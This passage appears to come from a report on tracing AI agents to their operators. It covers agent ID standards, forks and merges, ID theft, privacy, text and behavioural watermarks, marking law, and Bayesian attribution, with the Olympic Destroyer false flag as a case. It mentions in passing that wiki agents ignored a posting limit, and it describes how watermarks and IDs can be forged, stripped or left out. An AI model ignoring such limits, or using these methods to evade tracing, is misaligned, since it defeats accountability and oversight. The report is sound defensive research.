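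*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, which is working on signed requests from automated programs that visit websites. A site could use the signatures to check whether a visitor that claims to be a certain company's bot really is. On DseWiki, this could have replaced weeks of inference from usernames, cloud addresses and visitor logs, if the agents had signed their requests and the wiki had kept the signatures. AIPREF, a group whose work is sometimes confused with Web Bot Auth's, is developing a way for publishers to say how AI systems may use their content, but it doesn't authenticate visitors or check whether they obey.

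*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is the proposal closest to an investigator's needs, though it is at an earlier stage. It calls for records that show who initiated an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed. Logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each capture some of this, but no common method connects them when an agent's work crosses between organisations. The proposal would add a shared format for audit records and a way to pass audit information with each request. A related draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), aims to let an auditor reconstruct the whole chain from what the user wanted to what the agent did.

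The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session in July 2026 but held one at its San Francisco meeting that autumn. The agenda was limited to discussing the scope and a draft charter, with no presentations of solutions, so the participants were still defining the problem. In July, participants in a session on a broader effort, about how agents communicate, strongly supported forming a working group but did not support the scope as written, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*.

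Companies are moving faster. The W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) record a live demonstration by the company Vouched of its framework for agent identity, delegation credentials and audit trails. Vouched has donated the specification to outside bodies so that it can become a standard. The demonstration shows that the pieces can work together, but it can't show that other organisations will recognise the IDs, which are useful only if they do.

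The law requires less than these designs would provide. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues point out that people may still not know which system it is. They suggest that the notice could include an identifier. Governments could also extend the identity checks they already require for some financial transactions to agents that move large sums. In August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues wrote that existing efforts were still at an early stage and that the infrastructure for identifying and tracking agents was missing.

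### When one agent becomes several

An ID system must also define what counts as one agent. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that IETF participants at the San Francisco meeting discussed how loosely people had used OAuth's identifiers, sometimes for a piece of software and sometimes for one running copy of it. The difference rarely matters much for an ordinary app, but for agents it can determine whether anyone gets caught.

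Suppose someone runs an agent that resells concert tickets. On Monday the operator copies it, memory included, and the two copies trade as "Anna" and "City Tickets". On Tuesday the operator forks Anna into two versions that both keep the name. One continues as before, while the other is instructed to take deposits for tickets that don't exist. On Wednesday the operator merges the memories of City Tickets and the dishonest Anna into a new agent called "Max" and deletes all the others. On Thursday a customer complains that Anna stole a deposit.

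Under the rules Chan and colleagues suggest, each fork gets its own ID with a link to its ancestor, and a merged agent gets a new ID with links to everything that went into it. A retrained model gets a new system identifier linked to the old one. An agent that a user saves and reloads keeps its ID, since its history still helps explain its behaviour. The customer's receipt would therefore lead to the dishonest Anna, and from there back to the original agent and forward to Max. The registry has to keep these records after the agents are gone. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can handle agents that exist for anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

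The family tree doesn't settle who should bear the consequences. If Max starts with a clean record, any operator can get rid of complaints by copying or merging an agent. If every descendant inherits every complaint, a popular agent copied by thousands of people could be penalized for what one of them did. Compensation is simpler, because it can come from the principal, who was the same person all week. But if the operator had sold Anna on Tuesday morning, the record would need to show exactly when the principal changed. And if two people had merged their agents, Max would have two principals, who might each blame the other's agent.

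*How to Count AIs* shows that the name an agent gives itself is little help in tracing it. In the paper's story of a house that became a hub for computer crime, the agent that approved the illegal connection identified itself as a specific build of Claude, but nobody claims the agent. Some of the helper agents had shut down months before the FBI arrived. Signed IDs would at least have shown whether anyone had issued that name, and a lasting record would have shown what the helpers were.

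*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans, whose actions count legally only if they carry its digital certificate. This works well for contracts and loans, because the other side can refuse to deal without a certificate. It works less well for break-ins, because an agent probing a stranger's network has no reason to present a certificate and nobody is there to ask for one.

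The family tree is also incomplete whenever the issuer fails to notice a new copy. A company that runs agents for its customers can issue an ID whenever someone presses a "new chat" button. But a user can paste the contents of an old session into a new one, and the new ID would then have no link to the old one. Users can also combine agents from two companies in a program on their own computer, and neither company would see the result. Chan and colleagues note that a company could look for similarities between a user's sessions, but they consider this invasive and perhaps suitable only for high-stakes uses.

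### Stolen, rented and unchecked IDs

A stolen ID, like a stolen API key, leads investigators to an innocent person, but people may trust an official-looking ID more. Chan and colleagues warn that the victims of such a mistake may lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. They recommend that an ID should not be the only or decisive evidence in an investigation, and that everyone who can see an ID should be able to find out if it has been compromised.

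Some owners would willingly lend their IDs to friends or sell them, which the paper compares to buying alcohol for minors. It argues that owners will hesitate because a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. This should restrain an established business, but it won't restrain someone who registered an agent an hour ago to sell the ID. Services could give new IDs less access until they have built up a record, as online marketplaces often do with new sellers, though honest newcomers would also have to wait.

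If a registry requires only a legal person, a newly created front company can pass the check without stealing anything, and a court order may later reveal only the company's name and a rented mailbox. *How to Count AIs* proposes requiring identifiable human owners and compares the task to the checks banks make on their customers. This requirement is harder to get around, but someone can still pay a stranger to be the owner on paper.

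Registries may also fail to do the checking. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks at all. They point to evidence from 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This is probably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal of approval. A registry that earns its money from the operators it registers would also be tempted to skip checks, and if several registries compete, dishonest operators will look for the most careless one. Chan and colleagues propose oversight of the certifiers and transparency about how they work.

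Even an honest issuer can let an ID go out of date. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system card since the original release, according to Chan and colleagues. An ID linked to that card would have passed every signature check but described the wrong version.

### What identification reveals about users

The instructions a person gives an agent can reveal more about them than their browsing history does. In an example from Flanagan, someone asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company involved needs to know all of that. But if identifiers, delegated permissions and records of the user's intent travel from one service to the next, somebody may be able to piece together the whole request.

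Using a separate pseudonym for each service makes it harder to link a customer's activity across services but doesn't prevent it, since two services can still match the customer by card number, email address or an unusual combination of dates. If every hotel, pharmacy and newspaper checks with the identifier registry before serving an agent, the registry's query log shows where each principal's agents have been. Thieves could steal that log, a government could demand it, and attackers could use it to find the sites a wealthy person's agent visits and plant malicious instructions there. The registry could avoid much of this by giving agents signed proofs that services can check themselves, so that it never sees individual transactions.

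Requiring identifiers could do the most harm to people who need anonymity, such as a whistleblower who wants an agent to publish documents or a dissident who wants one to run an account. Chan and colleagues warn that even the threat of exposure can discourage whistleblowing and unusual ideas, and conclude that tying agents to identities won't be appropriate everywhere. Hadfield and colleagues would vary the requirement with the risk, as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

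A middle option is for the ID to prove only that some real person is responsible for the agent, without recording who. This would help a discussion forum keep out large numbers of fake accounts, but it wouldn't help a fraud victim, who couldn't get the person's name even with a court order because nobody would have it. Flanagan points out more generally that a service can often check that an agent has permission to do something without knowing who gave it. For many everyday transactions, then, a service could check only the delegation credential and not the principal's identity.

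IDs could also lead to unfair exclusion. If a service finds that an attribute correlates with fraud, it may turn away everyone who has it. Chan and colleagues compare this to software for detecting abusive language that is biased against African American English. They also worry that agents with IDs may deal mainly with each other. People who would rather not identify themselves might then have to choose between registering and losing access to much of the online economy.

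### Refusing agents that carry no ID

Malicious operators have no reason to register their agents unless they lose something by not doing so. Threatening to refuse unregistered agents works best when a service controls something that agents can't easily get elsewhere and already knows who its customers are. Banks are the clearest example. Chan and colleagues would begin with large financial transactions and services for contacting people, such as telephone companies. Hadfield and colleagues add AI chip rental and the synthesis of biological materials. An agent that can't pay, phone anyone or rent a computer is much less dangerous, even if it can still read the web.

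An ordinary website is in a weaker position because it first has to recognise that a visitor is an agent. Tests for telling people from machines have become unreliable, and the stricter they are, the more often real people have to prove they are human. A site also can't turn away all automated traffic, because much of it comes from ordinary programs that site owners want, such as search engine crawlers. Chan and colleagues point out that these programs have no agent IDs and that it may not be feasible to give them all one. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. That figure doesn't show how many agents identify themselves.

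Partial restrictions may work better. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments in which services would slow down agents without IDs but still let them in. Slowing an agent limits the damage it can do alone, but an operator with a thousand agents could divide the work among them. Services could also offer identified agents a faster, simpler interface designed for agents. The 2025 paper warned that this incentive might not last, because agents struggled with websites made for people but could soon get better at using them. The activity of OpenAI's agents on wikis and package libraries in 2026 suggests that many agents no longer need a special interface.

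Supporters of IDs can point to HTTPS, the encrypted connection that shows as a padlock in a browser, which spread without a central authority requiring it. Browsers began to warn users about sites without it, and a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt automated issuing certificates. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar service for people who run their own agents, so that an ID requirement wouldn't force them to go through a big company. But IDs that lead to a responsible person will probably cost more and spread more slowly than website certificates. A certificate mainly proves control of a web address, which software can check in seconds, while checking who a principal is takes documents and sometimes a human reviewer.

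Some capable agents will never carry an ID, because anyone can run an open-weight model without involving a company that would attach one. Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that such models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Refusing service to agents without IDs also doesn't stop agents that never request service, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

Chan and colleagues reply that IDs can speed up investigations even though no identity system prevents all misconduct. If nearly all legitimate agents had an ID, a missing ID would also be a reason for caution, which is how the FBI hoped to use Remote ID for drones. For now, people can infer almost nothing about an agent from a missing ID, because few expect agents to have one.

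Careless operators are the most likely to use IDs and benefit from them. OpenAI wasn't trying to hide its agents from RubyGems, and it could easily have added a signed ID to their requests. The operator would have to add the ID at a point the agents can't control, such as the gateway through which their traffic leaves the company's network. Otherwise, agents that ignore rules, as the wiki agents did with a limit on posting, might leave out an ID that got in their way. Even with this safeguard, any traffic that left by another route would lack an ID.

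## Watermarks in what agents write and do

An agent ID is separate from the agent's work, so it can be lost when somebody copies the work or when traffic leaves by an unexpected route. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the work itself, either in the words an agent writes or in the actions it chooses. Somebody with the right key can detect it. If OpenAI had watermarked its agents' posts on DseWiki, testing the posts for the watermark might have replaced some of the inference from usernames and visitor logs. But somebody could also forge a watermark to make an innocent company look guilty.

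### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one partly at random. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues showed how to hide a watermark in these choices. A secret key and the preceding token determine which part of the vocabulary to favour at each step, and the software makes those tokens slightly more likely. For example, it might pick "sofa" instead of "bed" after "the cat slept on the", and a reader wouldn't notice the change.

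People who write without the key use favoured tokens only about as often as chance predicts. Somebody who has the key can work out which tokens were favoured at each position, count them and calculate:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *g* is the number of those that are favoured, and *γ* (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that the key favours at each step. An unmarked text should contain about *γT* favoured tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, or how much the count typically differs from *γT* by chance. So *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds *γT*.

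Suppose a text has 200 tokens and the key favours half the vocabulary, so that *γ* = 0.5. An unmarked text of that length would contain 100 favoured tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, *z* is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. An unmarked text has a chance of roughly 1 in 90,000 of scoring that high, so the score is strong evidence about a single suspicious email. But a search through a million unmarked texts would produce about 11 false alarms, and testing every text against ten companies' keys would produce about ten times as many.

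The result depends heavily on length. A text of only 40 tokens with 65% favoured, as in this example, has a *z* of just 1.9, and about 3% of unmarked texts would score at least as high. Editing also weakens the evidence. If someone replaces half of the 200-token text with their own writing, the expected number of favoured tokens falls to 115 and *z* to 2.1, which about one unmarked text in 60 would reach. The software can do little to mark passages where only one token will do, such as a date or a quotation.

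The formula treats every token as a separate test. A text that repeats a phrase many times breaks this assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated combination only once.

### From research to everyday products

The 2023 scheme changes the model's probabilities, which can make its writing slightly worse. Later schemes use the key in the random draw instead, so each token keeps roughly its original probability. Google's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, is one of these. Google evaluated it on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, according to *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers have tied the mark to a sentence's meaning instead of its exact tokens to help it survive rewording. Translation can still substantially weaken many text watermarks.

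By late 2026, several large companies were using or introducing text watermarks. Anthropic marks text from Claude models released since 2 August and is adding the mark to older models. The marking applies worldwide and covers the chat interface, the API and the coding agent Claude Code, according to the United Nations University. Anthropic says the mark stays with copied text and may survive some editing. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has built its SynthID watermark into Gemini.

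OpenAI at first concentrated on watermarking images and audio. On 5 October it announced text watermarks in the EU for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, according to the Japanese business website Timewell (2026). A month later, Timewell could not confirm that the watermarks had reached individual users.

### What a mark in a text can show

An investigator with a marked blog post or scam email can use the mark to identify which model provider to contact, instead of asking every large provider to search its records. That provider's records might then lead to an account, but the mark alone can't. InfoQ reports that Claude's watermark contains no customer identity, prompt or conversation details, so it doesn't distinguish one customer's text from another's.

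A mark also doesn't prove that the model composed the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that text may test positive even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated something a person wrote. Someone who writes a defamatory article and asks Claude to fix the commas could therefore end up with a marked article. In the Rathbun case, a mark might have revealed one of the models the agent used, but it wouldn't have shown whether the operator wrote or ordered the attack on Shambaugh.

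A missing mark is even weaker evidence. Anthropic warns that its detector may miss text that is short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing, and unmarked text could also have come from a model that adds no mark.

### Why clicks and tool calls need a different kind of mark

An agent that books a flight may leave a search, a few clicks and a payment, but hardly any text. Text watermarks don't help much here, according to An and colleagues, for two reasons. First, an agent uses many tokens to choose a single action, and a watermark's slight push on each token affects the wording of the decision more than the decision itself. Second, outsiders rarely see those tokens. An and colleagues cite a survey in which 82.8% of 29 commercial agent platforms showed only the final actions.

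In an example from *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a model writes that Alice bookmarked a post with the tag #TravelInspiration. The agent's software turns this sentence into two actions, bookmarking and tagging, and discards the words that could have carried a watermark.

A behavioural watermark uses the agent's choice of actions instead. An agent looking for a hotel may have several sensible next steps, such as comparing prices or reading reviews, and a key can influence which one it takes. When only one step is sensible, the key has no choice to influence, so that step cannot carry the watermark.

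### Hiding an identifier in an agent's choices

AgentMark hides a whole identifier, written as a string of bits (ones and zeros). Before each step, the agent lists its possible actions and gives each a probability. Suppose it gives 50% to comparing prices, 30% to reading reviews and 20% to asking the user. AgentMark divides these probabilities into groups in which every action is equally likely:

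| Group | How often the key selects it |
|---|---|
| Compare prices | 20% |
| Compare prices, read reviews | 20% |
| Compare prices, read reviews, ask the user | 60% |

The key selects a group, and the next bits of the message determine which action in the group the agent takes. Every action keeps its original probability. Comparing prices, for instance, gets all of the first group's 20%, half of the second group's 20% and a third of the last group's 60%, which adds up to 50%. A group with one action carries no information, a group with two carries one bit, and larger groups can carry more.

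To read the message, a verifier needs the key, a log of the agent's choices and the probability list from each step. Logs often have gaps, so AgentMark makes each hidden bit a combination of several bits of the identifier. The verifier can then recover the whole identifier from any part of the log that contains enough of these combinations.

Huang and colleagues tested AgentMark in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores, on ToolBench, a collection of tasks that require software tools, and in OASIS, a simulated social network. The agents did almost as well with the mark as without it. They completed 89.3% of one set of household tasks with the mark and 89.5% without it, and 59.7% of the tool tasks with the mark and 59.9% without it. A simpler watermark that made some actions more likely cut success on the same household tasks to 78.8%, though on a second set the loss was only 2.3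 percentage points.

The main constraint is that each choice can carry little information. The household tasks had room for about 1.2 to 1.3 bits per step, but the tool tasks had room for only 0.49, or about five bits per task. At five bits per task, a 128-bit identifier would take at least 26 tasks. A verifier also needs more bits than the identifier itself requires, to rule out a coincidence. With eight extra bits, fewer than 1% of unmarked logs passed, and with 14 or more, none did in 1,000 trials.

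AgentMark also depends on the verifier having an exact record of what the agent saw. When Huang and colleagues reworded that record without changing its meaning, the agent made the same choice at only 49% of steps, and the hidden bits matched at 16.8%. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published test script kept the key for each step fixed, although rewording would normally change the key too, so the loss could be larger in practice.

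### Marking the order of actions

SeqWM, designed by An and colleagues, only tests whether a log matches a particular key and carries no identifier. The agent's last three actions and the key determine which next actions to favour, so the mark lies in the transitions between actions. After searching, opening a page and comparing prices, for example, the agent might be slightly more likely to read reviews than to ask the user. SeqWM draws eight overlapping sets of favoured actions at each step and gives the most weight to actions that appear in several of them.

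SeqWM's watermark depends on the preceding actions rather than on step numbers, which helps when part of the log is missing. If a watermark depends on step numbers, a single gap gives every later action the wrong number. In SeqWM, a missing action spoils at most four transitions, the one that leads to it and the three that include it in their history. In tests, detection stayed nearly perfect when a few actions were missing and got gradually worse as more disappeared.

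SeqWM's detector scores the same log with 1,000 wrong keys and counts how many score at least as high as the real one. The simple formula for text doesn't work here because the transitions overlap and agents often repeat themselves. An and colleagues tested the detector with three small models on ToolBench, ALFWorld and OASIS, a simulated social network, and got *z*-scores between 2.5 and 11.4. In eight of the nine combinations, no wrong key scored as high as the real one. In the ninth, on OASIS, about nine did.

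A comparison with 1,000 wrong keys can't show that a chance match is rarer than about 1 in 1,000. That may be enough to check one log against one suspected company. An investigator searching thousands of logs would need to compare each log with many more wrong keys, or expect several false matches.

### Forged marks

If a watermark is lost, the case may go unsolved, but a forged watermark can lead investigators to someone innocent. Forging text watermarks can be cheap. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an attacker spent less than $50 on queries to a watermarked model and learned enough to imitate its watermark. The imitations succeeded more than 80% of the time on average.

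*DualGuard* (2025) considers an attacker who, instead of imitating a watermark, adds harmful content to text that already has a genuine one. The mark often survives, and the provider may get the blame for words its model never wrote. *DualGuard* proposes a pair of signals that agree in harmless text and diverge where someone has inserted something malicious. False matches might also arise without an attacker. An and colleagues describe research in which a model trained on another model's marked text inherited the watermark, so a company could conceivably copy a competitor's mark by accident.

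Forgers may have many of an agent's logs to study. Rahaman and colleagues imagine a marketplace that disputes a purchase by a shopping agent. The agent's actions may have passed through the servers of several companies besides the one that runs it, which researchers in this field call its owner. Each of those companies could have kept copies of many earlier logs. If the key biases the agent toward the same actions whenever a situation recurs, anyone with enough logs can learn the pattern and produce a new log that seems to come from the owner.

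AgentAnchor combines the secret key with a new public identifier for every session, so what someone learns from one session doesn't help them forge the next. In a test of this design, an attacker received 200 marked logs from household tasks and altered 50 unmarked logs to look like the owner's. The attacker repeated this against four ways of building the key. The verifier checked whether each forgery matched the named owner and, more strictly, whether it pointed to that owner alone out of 256 possible identifiers.

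| What the key depends on | Genuine logs detected (of 50) | Forgeries that passed (of 50) | Forgeries attributed to the owner (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions, similar to AgentMark | 48 | 17 | 8 |
| Recent actions, similar to SeqWM | 47 | 9 | 4 |
| General meaning of what the agent recently saw | 45 | 41 | 21 |
| The same, plus a new session identifier (AgentAnchor) | 44 | 1 | 0 |

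The session identifier made a large difference, especially between the last two designs, which are otherwise identical. The experiment used only AgentMark's and SeqWM's methods of building keys, so it doesn't show how often forgeries would fool those systems. The attacker was also unusually well informed, because the logs it studied included marked versions of the tasks it was forging.

The one forgery that got past AgentAnchor probably passed by chance. The verifier accepts a log if the chance of a coincidence is at most 1 in 1,000, and it judged forgeries 672 times in Rahaman and colleagues' main test. A forger who makes 1,000 attempts should therefore expect about one to pass. A marketplace could limit how many claims each party may submit.

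AgentAnchor works only if nobody reuses a session identifier. When the attacker had already seen marked logs from the sessions it was forging, 44 of the 50 forgeries passed and the verifier attributed 25 to the owner. Rahaman and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier or the marketplace issue the identifiers and keep a record of them.

Even a strong key doesn't stop someone from copying genuine actions. Ji and colleagues' design cut the success rate of forgeries built from new actions from 100% to about 21% at its default setting and about 1% at a stronger one. But forgeries assembled from the owner's observed behaviour passed 76% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, while the owner's genuine logs passed 88% to 98% of the time. Ji and colleagues say they have no solution for this. A mark in a log is therefore evidence that the owner's agent made some of these choices at some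 point, but not that it made them in this order or for this customer. To establish that, an investigator would need independent records, such as the marketplace's.

### Marks that don't survive

A single log can contain too little evidence to identify its owner, even when nobody has tampered with it. AgentAnchor's verifier matched 47 of 50 household logs to the owner but picked out the right identifier in only 42. Of 30 logs from a simulated shopping site, it matched 17 and picked out the right identifier in 13. With logs combined in groups of five, the verifier identified the owner of every group. It never matched an unmarked log to anyone.

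Damaged logs were much harder to attribute. With 30% of the steps missing, the verifier matched only 13 of the 50 household logs and couldn't identify the owner of any single log, though it identified the owners of eight of the ten groups of five logs. Some kinds of tampering erased the evidence completely, even from groups. But the verifier is designed to give no answer when the evidence is unclear, which helps protect people from false accusations. It named the wrong owner in only eight of 2,970 decisions about altered single logs.

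Rewording logs can also make a watermark undetectable. In Ji and colleagues' tests on tool tasks, a watermark tied to the exact names of actions was detectable in every unaltered set of logs but in only 5% to 17% of reworded ones. A version tied to the meaning of actions was detectable in 49% to 66% of reworded sets, but in only 71% to 84% of unaltered ones. On household tasks, this version's detection rate after rewording was 92% to 97%. *TRACE* (2026) combines two patterns in the same log, one meant to survive missing steps and the other to survive rewording.

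These tests used standard simulations and mostly small models, and none used logs from a deployed commercial agent. They also assume the verifier has a detailed log.

### Who can check a mark, and whom it names

A behavioural watermark requires the operator to add the mark before anything goes wrong and to help provide the key and the logs afterwards. AgentMark and AgentAnchor also need the probability the agent gave each possible action, which the public never sees. The people who traced the agents on DseWiki had only posts and server logs, so they couldn't have used either method.

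Behavioural marks are therefore better suited to disputes between companies that already know each other. For example, a marketplace could require agents to carry a mark, and a company accused over a suspicious log could ask for a test. The result would still depend on who did the testing, because a guilty company could supply the wrong key or claim that all its agents carry a mark when some don't. Giving the key to an outsider in advance would stop the company from switching it later, but anyone with AgentAnchor's key can create marks in any owner's name, so the outsider would have to be trustworthy.

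A public detector for text watermarks would help victims, but it could also show forgers whether their attempts were working. The attackers in the AgentAnchor tests didn't have this feedback. According to Timewell, Claude's detector was still a private preview in early November 2026, so someone in Shambaugh's position couldn't simply have pasted in an article to check it for a watermark.

Marks usually identify a model or an owner rather than a user, partly by choice. Thirty bits are enough to give each of a billion people a different number. At the rate AgentMark achieved on tool tasks, about eight tasks would carry those bits and a few extra to guard against chance matches. Such a mark would make it easier to trace a harmful log to a person, but it would also let anyone with the key link everything a customer's agent did, harmful or not. *TRACE* acknowledges that tools of this kind could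 track harmless users, but concludes that the benefits for accountability outweigh the risks.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in watermarking. Software usually adds the watermark when it picks each token or action from the probabilities the model has calculated. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer also controls that software and can leave the watermark out. Researchers have trained models to reproduce a text watermark without that software, but anyone who downloads such a model can train it further, which may remove the watermark.

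### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that it can be detected. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

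The Act doesn't specify a technique, but the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers a recognised way to comply. *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that signatories must watermark plain text of more than 200 tokens, even if detection is less reliable than for other media. Shorter text is exempt because current methods can't mark it dependably. Text in a file such as a PDF must carry signed metadata as well as a watermark. Detection should generally be free, but companies may for now limit plain-text detection to verified experts such as authorities, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers.

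China relies more on labels than on watermarks. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead the public. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, containing their name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, and they forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. The reference number could help a provider find the account behind a file if it has kept the records, which goes further than the EU requires. But text in a chat or on a web page has no file metadata to hold the number.

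Both sets of marking rules apply to content, not actions, so an agent can click, pay or call a tool without leaving a mark. The European Commission also excludes source code, as well as machine-to-machine output that no person sees. The code in the RubyGems packages would therefore not need a mark even today. A long email from an agent to a person would normally need one, but under the code of practice a short chat message would not.

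The Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, is closer to what a victim needs. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidelines add that an agent must disclose whom it is acting for, both at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation. The MJ Rathbun account said it was an AI agent but not whose, so it met only half of that standard. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and they call only for a statement. An operator who wants to stay hidden can have the agent give a false name, so the recipient would still need a signed credential or other evidence to check it.

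## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Usernames, wreckage and watermarks can suggest who operates a system without proving it. Someone then has to judge how likely it is that the suspect is the operator, and whether that is likely enough to justify blocking an agent, filing a lawsuit or launching a missile.

### Combining clues

Suppose AI agents have damaged a library's website, and an investigator suspects a particular AI company. Before considering the clues, the investigator estimates the odds that the company's agents did it. These prior odds might depend on how many companies run agents that could have done the damage, and how often each company's agents have caused similar trouble. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the prior odds are 1 to 9, or a 10% chance.

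For each clue, the investigator then estimates how many times more likely it would be to turn up if the company's agents were responsible than if somebody else was. This number is the clue's likelihood ratio. A clue that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and is worthless. Multiplying the odds by each ratio in turn gives the new odds:

| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
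|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The company's initials are in the usernames | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The agents used the company's usual cloud service | 4 | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| They used an unusual method known from the company's earlier agents | 10 | 120 to 9, or about 13 to 1 | 93% |

Someone who started with prior odds of 1 to 99 would reach only 55% from the same clues. An investigator who reports a percentage should therefore explain the prior odds behind it.

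Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent. They aren't if someone has published a report on how the company's agents behave, because an impostor could copy all three clues from it. Suppose that, if the company is innocent, there is about a 1 in 10 chance that an impostor copied them. The combined ratio for the three clues is then only about 10, instead of 120. The odds become 10 to 9, and the probability falls to about 53%.

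A fourth clue from the same report would hardly help, since the impostor could have copied that too. But the impostor couldn't have copied the cloud service's billing records. If those also matched the company, with a ratio of 20, the probability would rise to 96%.

### Clues that are hard to fake

Names, languages and writing styles are easy to fake. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study, describes a Russian-speaking hacking group that used a document written on a Spanish speaker's computer and added Arabic text and Hindi characters. It also describes an April 2015 attack that took the French television network TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours. The attackers posted Islamic State propaganda under the name "CyberCaliphate", and many people believed the claim of responsibility, partly because the group had an obvious motive. By June, the security company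 FireEye had traced the attack to APT28, a hacking group linked to the Russian government.

Account records, supply chains and control of infrastructure are harder to fake. An impostor can put a false payment in a cloud company's records only by opening an account in the suspect's name or taking over a real one. Leaving the suspect's drone parts at the scene requires getting hold of them, which is easy if they are on general sale and difficult if only one factory makes them for one army. An impostor who wants to attack from the suspect's own servers has to break into them first. Hackers do this often enough that a server's address alone is weak evidence against its owner, but months of undisturbed control over a company's internal network would be hard to explain if the company had nothing to do with it.

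It also matters when a clue appeared, as with the RubyGems packages, because an impostor can't copy habits that nobody has seen yet.

No type of clue stays reliable forever. Davis and colleagues warn that if investigators treat one technical clue as the equivalent of DNA, capable attackers will work on faking it, and someone did almost exactly that within a year of the warning.

### The forged fingerprint at the 2018 Winter Olympics

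On 9 February 2018, malicious software later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. Security companies soon found similarities to several known groups. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, concluded that such a mixture of clues might be a sign of a false flag (evidence planted to make an action look like someone else's).

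The most persuasive clue pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows software add a hidden record called a Rich header, which lists what went into the program. The part of Olympic Destroyer that erased files had a header identical to that of an earlier Lazarus program. The Russian security company Kaspersky, quoted by Security Affairs, called this a "100% match" with Lazarus and found no overlap with any other file it knew of, harmless or malicious.

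Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains how the company's researchers discovered the forgery by comparing the header with the program it was supposed to describe. According to the header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's tools. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that version came out, and its startup code could only have come from the 2010 version. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. The researchers also found another version of the software, apparently built in a hurry after the attack, which had a genuine header. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) adds that the North Korean attacks had always used passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123".

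Two programmers would almost never produce exactly the same header by chance, but the investigator's likelihood ratio also has to account for copying. If there was a 1 in 20 chance that someone copied the header, the ratio was at most about 20, however rare the header was.

Exposing the forgery didn't show who was behind it. SecurityWeek reports that Kaspersky also found evidence suggesting APT28, while the security company Intezer found links to China. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks* reports that the prosecutors described a failed Russian attempt to blame North Korea. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) says the charges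 are only accusations until they are proven beyond a reasonable doubt.

### What courts require

In civil cases, such as claims for damages, courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries generally ask whether the claim is more likely true than not. *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (Bills, 2025) puts this at a probability above 50%. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which many writers put at 90% to 95% and some at 98%. American courts also use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for civil cases with especially serious consequences. Courts in many continental European countries instead ask whether the judge is personally convinced.

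The library's investigator could therefore win a civil case at 93% and perhaps at 53%, but might not secure a conviction at either. Courts don't do this calculation, though, and they also consider how complete the evidence is. A judge may be reluctant to rely on 53% if nobody has asked for the billing records.

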